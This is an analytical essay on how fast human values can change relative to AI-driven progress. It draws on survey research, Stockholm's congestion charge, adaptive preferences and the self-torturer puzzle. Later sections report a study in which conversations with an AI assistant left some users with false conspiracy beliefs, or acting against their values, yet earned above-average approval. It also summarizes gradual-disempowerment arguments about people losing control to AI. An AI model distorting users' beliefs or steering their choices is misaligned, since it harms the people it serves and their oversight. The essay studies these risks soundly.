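Studies that follow people for longer find more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, drew on six long-running surveys and argued that early experience has lasting effects but adults can still change, especially after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* tries to settle the dispute by measuring how much people change, not only whether they do. Across 609 survey questions in five countries, change within a person was common but generally small.

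These results are mildly encouraging for gradual transformation, under which people would live through the kind of transition that seems to change them. But they give little reason to expect people's values to change greatly every few years.

### Generational replacement

Even when adults keep their views, a society can change as older people die and younger people grow up with different views. Sociologists call this generational, or cohort, replacement. In 1972 more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Some of those people must have changed their minds, but research on similar attitudes suggests that replacement accounted for much of the decline.

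Generational replacement cannot go faster than people age. As a rough illustration, suppose everyone is an adult for 60 years, from 18 to 78, and no adult's values change. About one sixtieth of the adult population is replaced each year, so even if every new adult holds the new value, it takes 30 years to reach half the adult population and 60 years to reach all of it. Values that adults rarely revise therefore take at least several decades to shift across the population, however well the planner explains the change.

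Longer lives would raise the minimum time. If adulthood lasted 120 years, the new value would need 60 years to reach half the population. Adults who stayed healthy that long might stay open to new ideas longer, but nobody has yet observed such adults.

Families slow generational change further by passing on their views, so young adults may still hold some of the old values. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln studied Germans born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived in a divided country. Those with a parent from the East tended to be more favourable to state support, though the difference was statistically clear on only two of the five questions. Growing up in an eastern state made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for where the parents came from.

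Replacement also complicates stepwise approval. If values change mainly because new people replace earlier ones, many of those who approve the later stages will never have experienced the earlier stages.

### A century of change in a decade

Some forecasts of technological change leave far less time than this. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply is growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI systems do as much research as people, total research effort will grow at a rate closer to that of AI. They add that progress may be even faster than a century's worth in a decade. It would be uneven, with mathematics and computing speeding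 up more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

To illustrate faster change, one thought experiment compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb early in 1927. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. In another version, the century takes its usual hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the simple model, the two versions are equivalent because the gap depends only on the ratio of *r* to *k*, so speeding the world up tenfold has the same effect as slowing people down tenfold.

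MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that human thinking and institutions would not speed up along with technology, so societies could no longer learn by trial and error over a lifetime. They do not claim that rapid progress would be worse than ordinary progress. Slowing down might not help enough, since change would still be faster than in any past period even with the slowdown proposed in the *AI 2040* plan.

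The century being compressed includes human rights, feminism, decolonisation and environmentalism as well as jets and antibiotics. AI systems might produce new moral and political ideas as quickly as new medicines. But people took decades to argue over the earlier ideas and live by them, and evidence from Germany and the United States suggests that this process would be hard to speed up. Most adults could keep the values they had at the start of a compressed century, even as it brought a century's worth of new technology and philosophy.

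### Which values would have to change

It would not always be a problem if values changed more slowly than technology, because much technical progress requires no new values. A parent who wants her children to be healthy can accept a better vaccine for the same reason she accepted the last one. Christiano's plan exempts such improvements from the slow pace. Honesty and kindness would not need to change either, and most people would consider it a failure if these values changed to suit the machines.

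In other cases people have no settled values to revise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect societies to need norms about the rights of digital beings, meaning AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, and about who may claim resources in space. Few adults have long-held opinions on asteroid mining, for example. They may form views quickly, as many Americans did on same-sex marriage once the subject became prominent. But political leaders helped to shift those views, and whoever speaks first on a new subject could have a lot of influence. If people's first opinions then settle as firmly as most of their others, the early years will matter a great deal.

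The hardest cases are old values that suit the old conditions. If machines did most paid work, people would have to decide how far the state should support those without wages, and whether people who don't earn a living still deserve to live well. These are close to the questions in the German survey, where views moved for about a decade and then nearly stopped. With a maximum gap of 20 units and the two values of *k* from the question about illness, conditions in the model can move by 1.8 units a year if values change at the earlier speed, but only 0.2 at the later one. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, but a ninefold difference on a single question means that planners can't work out one safe speed for a whole society.

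The planner could instead set a separate pace for each part of a change, letting the parts that need no new values go quickly. The planner might then be tempted to speed up the slow parts by raising *k*. Public debate and better information can raise it, but so can propaganda. East Germany's government controlled the schools, the press and television for more than forty years, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln list indoctrination among the possible reasons why its citizens came to favour a strong state. In the model, the gap would be small whether a population had learned to value its new conditions or had merely been trained to accept them.

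## Whether approval after living with a change can be trusted

When a council asks residents whether they accept the stage they just lived through, a yes can mean two different things. Suppose Joan, who lives in the imagined town, opposed handing road repairs to the AI system. She enjoyed the meetings where people argued about whose street should be repaired first, and she was good at them. Two years later she tells the council that the new arrangement is better and that she doesn't miss the meetings. The council wants to hand over building permits next and counts her as a supporter.

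Joan may have discovered that the system fixes poor streets sooner than the old committee did, or she may have stopped wanting a say because she could no longer have one. In the first case she has learned something, which is the point of introducing change in stages. In the second she has only adjusted, and people can adjust to bad arrangements as well as good ones.

### Adaptive preferences

The classic treatment of the second possibility is the philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. For Elster, a preference is adaptive if a person came to hold it because her options were limited, through a process she was unaware of. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this process as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have.

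Elster separated this from two changes that look much the same from outside. A person may deliberately train herself to want what she can get, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do. He called that character planning and did not object to it. Or she may learn by trying both options, in which case the change should last. If a woman moves from the country to the city, comes to prefer the city, and still prefers it after moving back, she has probably learned something, whereas a preference that flips every time she moves only reflects where she is living.

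Elster was arguing against utilitarians who measure a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. A gradualist who takes every approval at face value has the same problem. On Elster's account, Joan's approval is worth little if she lost interest in the meetings because the council abolished them, but a good deal if she compared the roads before and after. If the process was unconscious, though, Joan cannot tell the council which of these happened.

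The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum reached the problem by thinking about severe poverty. People who have been poor or subordinate all their lives may say they are content because they have lowered their hopes to what seems possible. A government that took them at their word would have little reason to help. Sen and Nussbaum therefore give more weight to what a person is able to do and be than to how satisfied she feels. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes taking part in the political choices that govern one's life. If Joan can no longer influence what happens to her street, she has lost something important, even if she tells the council she is satisfied.

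This avoids guessing at Joan's unconscious, but whoever writes the list will rely on values they formed before the change. Gradual transformation is supposed to let people revise those values. For example, a good life in an automated town may need fewer meetings.

In a 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner argued that many of them are rational. A man who gives up hope of playing the piano professionally and comes to love singing in a choir need not be fooling himself. For Bruckner, such a preference counts if the person still endorses it on reflection. The weakness of this test is that people reflect with the values they have now, so someone who has adjusted thoroughly enough will endorse the result.

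Serene Khader, who writes about development work with women in poor countries, argues that outsiders can fail to respect the women they are trying to help. They may see a deprived woman accept her situation and conclude that she cannot think for herself, when she has made the best bargain available and knows what she gave up. Khader does worry about preferences that damage a person's basic flourishing and that the person would probably give up under better conditions, but she wants outsiders to work with the person to find out whether a preference is of this kind. Joan might tell them that she gave up two evenings of meetings a month for a road without holes, and that she would take both if anyone offered. Her answer would be neither sour grapes nor enthusiasm, and a yes-or-no poll would not record it.

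### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm came unusually close to carrying out the procedure. In January 2006 it began charging drivers to cross a line around the inner city. The mayor, a Social Democrat, had promised not to introduce the charge, but the national party gave way to the Greens, whose support it needed to govern. The authorities ended the charge after seven months, and the city voted seven weeks later. Fifty-three percent voted to bring it back, and it returned permanently in 2007.

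Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, brought together six surveys, each asking between 1,600 and about 3,000 people how they would vote in a referendum on the congestion charge. The percentages below leave out those who didn't know.

| Survey | State of the charge | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Trial under way | 53% |
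| December 2007 | Permanent for about four months | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

Most commentators concluded that people changed their minds because they saw the charge work. Traffic across the line fell by about 22 percent, and congestion by 30 to 50 percent. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues reported in *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006* that travel times improved enough for the public to notice, and considered this pivotal to the change in attitudes. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010) surveyed people before and after the trial for *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*. Afterwards, people believed that the charge reduced congestion, pollution and parking problems more than they had expected, and cost them less. Schuitema and colleagues concluded that acceptance rose because people had experienced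 these benefits.

By 2014 Eliasson no longer thought that support had grown mainly because people learned the charge improved traffic. The share of people who believed the charge reduced congestion rose only a little in 2006, then stayed level while support jumped by 12 points. By 2010 that share had fallen back to roughly where it started, but support had not. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among the drivers who paid most often, it rose from 15 to 53 percent. If learning about traffic had been the main reason, people who noticed no improvement should have changed their minds much less.

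His argument is good but not decisive. The surveys drew new samples each time, so the people who saw no effect in 2011 were not the same group as in 2005. Some may have noticed the emptier roads in 2006, become supporters, and remained so after forgetting what the traffic used to be like, as people often keep a conclusion after forgetting the evidence for it. Eliasson himself points out that 20 to 25 percent of the workforce change or start jobs each year, and that 15 to 20 percent of people move house, so fewer and fewer people have a relevant "before" to compare with.

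He considers several other explanations. People had feared packed trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures, and were relieved when none of this happened. They may also have been averse to losses. Before the trial, a driver weighs a new charge against a gain in time, whereas afterwards she would have to give up that time to stop paying the charge, and people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. The referendum and a later deal between the parties gave the charge the democratic legitimacy it had lacked because of the broken promise. The deal also earmarked the revenue for a new road, which reassured drivers that nobody was trying to stop them from driving.

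Eliasson prefers an explanation from social psychology. Few people had a settled opinion on road pricing, so they based one on their views about something they did care about, such as taxes, personal freedom or the environment. While politicians argued about whether driving was wrong, opinion hardened, even among people who would never pay. Once the argument ended, people came to see the charge as a practical measure, like a parking fee.

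Only some of these explanations involve learning whether the charge was a good idea. A driver who finds that the trains are not packed has learned something, but one who changes her mind because of loss aversion has no new facts. Legitimacy is harder to classify because it can be a good reason to accept a policy but has nothing to do with how well the policy works.

The vote is fairly strong evidence that residents' approval was not mere resignation. They no longer had to accept the charge when they voted, yet support was about the same as in the April survey of the wider county. City residents usually favoured the charge by about 3 points more than the county did, so support may have dropped slightly. Several suburbs also held non-binding votes, and adding these gives a majority against the charge. But only suburbs where polls already showed a majority against it held votes.

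In Gothenburg, which introduced a congestion charge in 2013, people's attitudes to the charge improved although their satisfaction with travel did not change, according to Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons learned from the implementation in Gothenburg* (2017). This was true both of people who changed how they travelled and of people who simply paid. Edinburgh and Manchester held referendums without any trial, and more than 70 percent of voters said no. In the University of Aberdeen's *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period*, Schuitema advises holding a trial where the effects are sure to be positive, because one that shows no benefit will probably reduce acceptance. This is sensible advice if a city has already decided it wants a charge, but a trial meant to find out whether the city should have one must be able to show no benefit.

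### Approval that comes before experience

People can also come to approve of a change before they have had time to learn anything about it. The psychologist Kristin Laurin tested this in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) by comparing opinions just before and just after a change took effect. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, her first study surveyed 29 San Francisco residents the day before the city's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles began and 50 the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably, but this is weak evidence by itself because the groups were small and made up of different people.

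The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. The smokers first estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. About half answered again two days before the ban and gave much the same estimates. The rest answered again two days after it and reported that they had smoked there less than they had first said. Laurin suggests that they adjusted their memories so that the ban would feel like less of a loss. But they had also just spent two days not smoking on patios, and some may have confused the new habit with the old one.

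Laurin's third study is the most convincing, because the same people answered throughout and she had registered her design and analysis in advance. She asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016 and again within three days after his inauguration in January. By then, they were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (Association for Psychological Science, 2018) reports the same pattern even among those who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony. So did people who said they had learned nothing new show this pattern. Laurin calls this rationalization, meaning that people find ways to feel better about a situation once it becomes part of their lives. Her studies cover days and do not show whether such a shift lasts for years.

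People may begin to approve of a change before it happens. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, argue that people find an outcome more attractive as it comes to seem more likely. But this depends on how certain the outcome seems. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would do so if officials voted for it, as they probably would. Students who thought the change was certain liked it more than those who read only the recommendation, while students who thought it was likely tended to like it less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

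In a second experiment, with 258 Americans, the researchers described a ban on using cell phones while driving. People who expected the ban to definitely take effect in the United States said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. If there was even a small chance that officials would reject the ban, people said that using a phone while driving mattered more to them. Neither effect appeared when the ban applied to India.

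These findings are a problem for gradual transformation, which promises people that they can go back. That promise may make them more hostile to a stage than they would be if it were permanent. Approval from residents who can still reverse a stage is therefore stronger evidence in its favor, while disapproval may partly reflect irritation at having something taken from them. A council that only wanted high approval would do better to announce that the stage is permanent.

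The laboratory evidence deserves some caution. Theories of rationalization draw on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting or thinking inconsistently. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses an unsuccessful attempt by many laboratories to reproduce one of that field's classic experiments. Laurin's field studies do not depend on that experiment, but they are too few to justify dismissing every favourable poll.

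### What people's ratings of an AI assistant show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared approval with signs of harm in real conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They count a conversation as disempowering if it leads a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really her own, or act in ways that do not fit her values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. For example, they looked for users who asked Claude whether a partner was a bad person, or who sent a breakup message that Claude had written. A version of Claude graded each conversation on a four-level scale, and in a test more than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's.

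Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 percent of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment.

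Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Some users became convinced of elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships because of them, and most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended. Ratings were well below average where users had let the assistant decide or act for them and this had visibly gone wrong. Some had sent a message the assistant drafted and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

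These ratings are weak evidence that people approve until they notice the harm. The researchers often identified the second kind of harm by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. They also could not know how the same users would have rated a less disempowering answer, and most conversations are never rated. A thumbs-up after an afternoon's conversation is also much less considered than Joan's opinion after two years.

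The study does identify a risk that did not arise with Stockholm's tolls, which is that an AI system can talk to people and so influence how they judge it. Joan may ask the town's AI system why it skipped her street, and a soothing answer would help to form her opinion of the system. A developer might also train such a system on residents' ratings. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues used a standard model of human preferences to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so training of this kind might not make the problem worse, but it would not correct it either.

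### Telling learning from adjustment

The simplest approach is to ask Joan what she found out. The council can check a specific claim, such as that the system repaired Mill Lane within a week of the frost, but it learns less if she says only that things seem fine. People are also often wrong about how they have changed. In Stockholm, more than half of those who became more favourable during the trial later said they had not changed their view. Drivers' reports implied that they had cut their trips across the line by 5 to 10 percent, but private trips had fallen by about 30 percent. People can also give excellent reasons for a false belief, as the users who had adopted conspiracy theories did. The council would do better to write down Joan's predictions before the stage begins and compare them with what happens.

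The council could also bring the committee back for a while and ask Joan which arrangement she would choose. This is close to Elster's idea that learning survives a return to the old situation, and Stockholm's pause before the vote did something similar. The test works only if the committee can still do its job. If its members have moved away and nobody kept the records, Joan will choose the AI system because the alternative is broken. Loss aversion also favours whatever people currently have, so she needs to live with the restored committee long enough for it to feel normal again. And if manipulation has changed Joan's values, she may sincerely choose the same arrangement every time.

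It also helps to compare residents who have a way out with those who don't. Suppose some residents can take their road complaints to a human official. If they like the AI system as much as everyone else does, resignation is a less likely explanation for the general approval. But people with a way out usually differ in other ways, such as having more money. Those who dislike a change most may also leave altogether, which raises the approval rate without anybody changing their mind. The council could avoid the first problem by assigning access to the official by lottery, but it would still have to allow for Laurin's finding that people who see a way out may resent a change more.

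A fourth clue is when approval rises. The council could poll residents when it announces the stage, the day before it starts, a few days after, and then through the first winter. People are probably rationalizing if approval jumps in the first week, before the system has mended anything, but they may be learning if it rises after the frost. Stockholm's surveys can't be used to tell these apart, because nobody asked the question between late 2005 and April 2006. Even well-timed polls could mislead, because some people learn very fast. Stockholm's traffic fell immediately, so a driver could have seen the benefit on her first morning. Others adjust slowly, as the people Sen and Nussbaum wrote about did over a lifetime, and their gradual rise in approval would look just like learning. Over longer periods, shifting baselines make approval even harder to interpret, because people forget the earlier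 conditions or never knew them.

None of these tests is conclusive, but they fail in different ways, so it is reasonable to trust Joan's approval if she passes all of them. If she can name the street, changed her mind after the winter, and still picks the AI system even with a working committee back in place, she has probably learned something about road repairs. The tests are weakest if the change has altered the values she judges by.

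### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of values

In such cases it helps to ask how the values changed. Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI and its risks, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that human values can be changed, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect those values. AI designers therefore have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

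In Ammann's account, the legitimacy of a value change depends on the process, not on whether the new values are better. Daniel suspects he is missing something about jazz, so he goes to concerts and listens for weeks until he starts to enjoy it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Daniel directed his own change and could have stopped at any point, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do either. Ammann proposes that self-determination, including the power to slow, stop or redirect the process, is a large part of what makes a change legitimate. The case is less clear for Finley, who gradually becomes a jazz enthusiast through a video platform's recommendations, because nobody forces the change but Finley hardly chooses it either.

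This is an attractive standard for gradual transformation because the procedure already includes pausing and going back. It also explains why a planner should not simply freeze people's present values. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann identifies "value collapse" as one way people lose the ability to develop their values. When an institution reduces something people care about to a score, they focus on the score and stop noticing what it leaves out. If the council surveys residents every month about repair times, Joan may come to judge the roads by repair times alone.

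Self-determination does not settle the hard cases, as Ammann acknowledges. One objector pointed out that people absorb the values of every new social group they join, mostly without deciding to, and that this is usually fine. Antidepressants act directly on the brain and can change what a person cares about, yet many people are glad to have taken them. If a patient freely chooses a drug and it has a severe effect nobody warned her about, her choice does not make the result acceptable. Another objector compared some good changes to a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Having a child is one such change, since a parent cannot safely pause to reconsider.

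A fuller account would need to say how much a person must know before her choice counts, since nobody can fully know a transformative experience in advance. It would also need a rule about concealment. Some philosophers think certain adaptive preferences are flawed because they depend on influences the person cannot be aware of. The council could apply this by telling Joan everything it did to win her over, including which streets it repaired just before the poll, and seeing whether she still approves. Elsa would probably defend the cult even after a full explanation, so the account would also have to consider whether people can still hear criticism of their new values and act on it.

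Joan's case raises a further difficulty, because Ammann's examples concern individuals and a town decides as a group. Joan voted against the first stage and lost, so although the town chose its own direction, she was changed in a way she had not chosen and could escape only by moving house. Large changes almost always have opponents, so an account that required everyone's consent would forbid nearly all of them. An account that required only a majority's consent would let 51 percent of the town decide what the rest will come to value.

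## How small accepted steps can add up to an unwanted result

Even if Joan and her neighbours judge every stage correctly, they could end up with a town they would have refused at the start. Handing over building permits may make sense once the AI system is repairing the roads, and handing over the budget may make sense once it is issuing permits, yet nobody ever weighs the automated town against the one they began with. People who worry about this kind of drift often compare it to boiling a frog, which supposedly jumps out of boiling water but stays in slowly warming water until it cooks.

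### The frog experiments

Nineteenth-century physiologists tested whether a frog would stay in water that was slowly heated. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the location of the soul, heated frogs in water by 3.8 degrees Celsius a minute. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed in the water, while an intact one tried to escape at 25 degrees. Later experimenters heated the water more slowly and reported that intact frogs stayed too. Heinzmann took 90 minutes to warm the water from about 21 to 37.5 degrees, and reported that a normal frog made no attempt to leave. In 1875 Carl Fratscher warmed two uninjured frogs by little more than a tenth of a degree a minute, and they stayed until they stopped breathing. Another frog tried to get out when he turned up the flame.

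Modern biologists reject the story. In 2018 researchers in São Paulo warmed 15 healthy bullfrogs in a dry container, at rates from 0.17 to 0.87 degrees a minute. All 15 left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 degrees, regardless of how fast they had warmed up. Of 15 severely dehydrated frogs, eight stayed and died. The slowest warming rate was about the same as Heinzmann's but faster than Fratscher's, so the test does not strictly rule out Fratscher's result. The story is also wrong about boiling water, which kills a frog before it can jump out.

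The healthy frogs reacted to how hot they were, so they got out even when the water warmed slowly. People often have more trouble with gradual change because they judge their situation by comparison. They may be unable to notice a single step, compare it only with recent conditions, or gradually change what they count as a problem.

### Steps too small to notice

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that gives him a constant electric shock, with 1,001 settings from 0 to 1,000. As the blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) explains, he cannot tell neighbouring settings apart, but he can distinguish settings that are far apart, and some settings are excruciating. Each week he may stay where he is or go up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down.

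Each week the choice looks easy, since the next setting feels just like the current one and he would be $10,000 richer. But at setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would give it all back to return to 0.

He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. No scale of value can represent these preferences, because each setting would have to score higher than the one before and the last would have to score lower than the first. He is therefore irrational under standard theories of rational choice, but knowing this doesn't tell him which of the thousand offers to refuse.

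Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy tried to find the mistake in the individual steps. Suppose the man samples the settings many times in a mixed order and describes each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent of the time. That difference would be evidence that the next setting hurts slightly more, and at some point the extra pain would no longer be worth the money.

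Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and that the puzzle survives even if he can just barely feel each increase. They also give the example of a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The trade is identical every time, so it doesn't stop being worthwhile at any particular cigarette.

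Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a series of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is. Someone writing a book can always read one more newspaper article and still finish, but if she always does so, she will never finish. They call writing the book a vague project because no particular moment of work is necessary to complete it. Living without much pain is another. It requires the self-torturer to stop at an acceptable point, and it permits him to refuse an offer that he would be right to accept if it were the only one. For example, a man with mild back pain should accept a single offer of $100,000 to take an injection that makes the pain imperceptibly worse.

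Critics doubt that vague projects explain the self-torturer's case. The post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so less pain is always somewhat better and we aren't trying to reach any vague level. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their reasoning fails both for the self-torturer and for most vague projects. In the sorites, an ancient paradox, removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough grains does. If the self-torturer's case is only another version of this paradox, it gives no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

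The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou accepts that the self-torturer's preferences may be circular, and looks for guidance in how he sorts outcomes into categories such as fine, bad and terrible. These categories have blurred edges, but he can tell that a life at setting 1,000 is terrible and that he could have had a good one, so it is irrational for him to end up there. Andreou's *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006) extends the problem to whole communities. Even a community whose members all want the same things can ruin its environment through acts that each do negligible harm.

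Andreou's version is more useful to a planner. Residents may be unable to say whether a town with 61 percent of its decisions automated is worse than one with 60 percent, but they can say whether they would call their town self-governing. The puzzle is another reason to avoid very small stages.

### Comparing only with recent conditions

Larger steps can escape notice too, if people forget what came before. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured later losses from there. The stocks had shrunk further by the time the next generation began work, and that generation took the smaller stocks as normal. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in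 the 1920s and complained about the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets. By the 1990s, there were no tuna there.

People's sense of what is normal can shift in less than a generation. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore and colleagues, 2019) examined more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but did so less if similar temperatures had occurred in recent years. Their idea of normal weather seemed to be based on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

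Moore and colleagues also measured how positive or negative the posts were overall. Unpleasant temperatures continued to lower people's mood after people had stopped remarking on them, so people had stopped thinking of the weather as unusual without adapting to it. This is different from an adaptive preference, in which people stop wanting what they have lost. A council therefore cannot take silence as approval. If Joan no longer mentions the meetings after five years, she may have stopped missing them, or she may just no longer find a town without meetings worth remarking on.

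### Categories that stretch or shrink

People can also change what they count as an example of the thing they are looking for. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots, from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about the effect or offered them money for consistent answers. People who looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals also widened those categories as examples became rarer.

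In these experiments people became stricter about ethics as clear violations grew rarer, the reverse of the boiling frog. A town whose AI system removes most unfair decisions could come to see trivial ones as outrageous, and conclude that things are as bad as ever. Drift towards a bad result needs the opposite effect, where people become more lenient as violations grow more common. Levari and colleagues found an effect in that direction too, at least for colours. When they made blue dots more common, people counted fewer shades as blue. Similarly, if the town's system began to ignore objections more often, residents might count only the worst cases as being ignored. Judging dots for an hour is very different from living in a town for years, so this is only a reason for caution.

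### Gradual disempowerment

Drift is central to one of the main arguments about how people could lose control of their future to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI system seizing power or suddenly becoming more capable. Someone applying co-author Nora Ammann's account of legitimate value change would ask how people came to accept each step.

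"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, people lose the influence they had from being needed, and then find it harder to exert influence through voting and buying. Institutions follow whatever incentives remain, including ones that were already bad for people. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when a company that no longer needs workers uses its wealth to change the law. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they may be unable to regain that influence.

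In the imagined town, the council replaces the clerk who issues building permits with an automated system. The system is cheaper and faster, and residents approve. But the clerk could refuse to sign an illegal permit for the mayor's cousin, and the mayor knew it. Nobody voted to give up this protection, because nobody had listed it among the clerk's duties. The town could lose a similar protection with every job it automates, even though each change seems sensible, and even urgent when rivals automate sooner.

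*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. By this definition, the town is not disempowered after the clerk leaves, as long as it could hire and train another one.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also helped make the original argument, draw a similar distinction for individuals. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still go where she wants. Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI assistants to outcompete people working alone before AI systems replace people altogether. If the work of such teams reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people care about while people are still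 doing it. Among conversations that Claude's users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not know why, and a change in the kind of people who leave ratings may have contributed.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend either on AI systems that do not do what people want or on a few people gaining power over the rest. People would no longer earn wages, but they would still own the companies and machines, could tax whatever AI systems earned, and would remain the customers for the culture that machines produced. The essay describes it as hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them. It gives a rough guess that a future in which everyone loses power to well-behaved AI is ten times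 less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for the town's residents, whose approval would stop mattering either way. Defenders of the original argument also reply that companies and governments, more than individuals, will decide what AI systems do. A system that faithfully serves one of them serves the public only as well as that organisation does.

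The same essay suggests leaving much of the problem until it appears, because a slow change gives people time to understand it and AI to help them respond. The case for gradual transformation relies on the same argument, which works only if people notice the change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease so subtly that nobody notices until people have already given up authority. It suggests following the same systems over time, as long-term medical studies follow patients.

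In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that the decline would be smooth enough to go unnoticed. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a related scenario by Kasirzadeh that uses the boiling frog metaphor, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives. The future could then branch or reverse, so a steady decline is unlikely.

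Jedlička is probably right about losses that people feel, such as a lost job. Losing the permit clerk's power to refuse is different, because no resident could point to the day it made her worse off. Drift is most likely where a loss is spread thinly and has no obvious victim, so a town could fight bitterly over jobs and still lose protections like the clerk's without argument. The idea had reached a general audience by October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem."

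### Reviewing the whole

A council that compares each stage only with the previous one can allow a large total loss without breaking its own rule. Suppose it measures residents' influence by how often an objection changes a decision, and allows any stage that lowers this rate by no more than 2 percent. After 35 stages that each lower it by the full 2 percent, the rate is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent, of its original level. If the council also refuses to let the rate fall more than 10 percent below its original level, it has to stop after five such stages.

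*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) builds this kind of fixed comparison into a mathematical model of a person who relies on an AI adviser. Slightly simplified, its measure of disempowerment at time *t* is

*Dis*(*t*) = *V*(alone, at the start) − expected *V*(as she now behaves)

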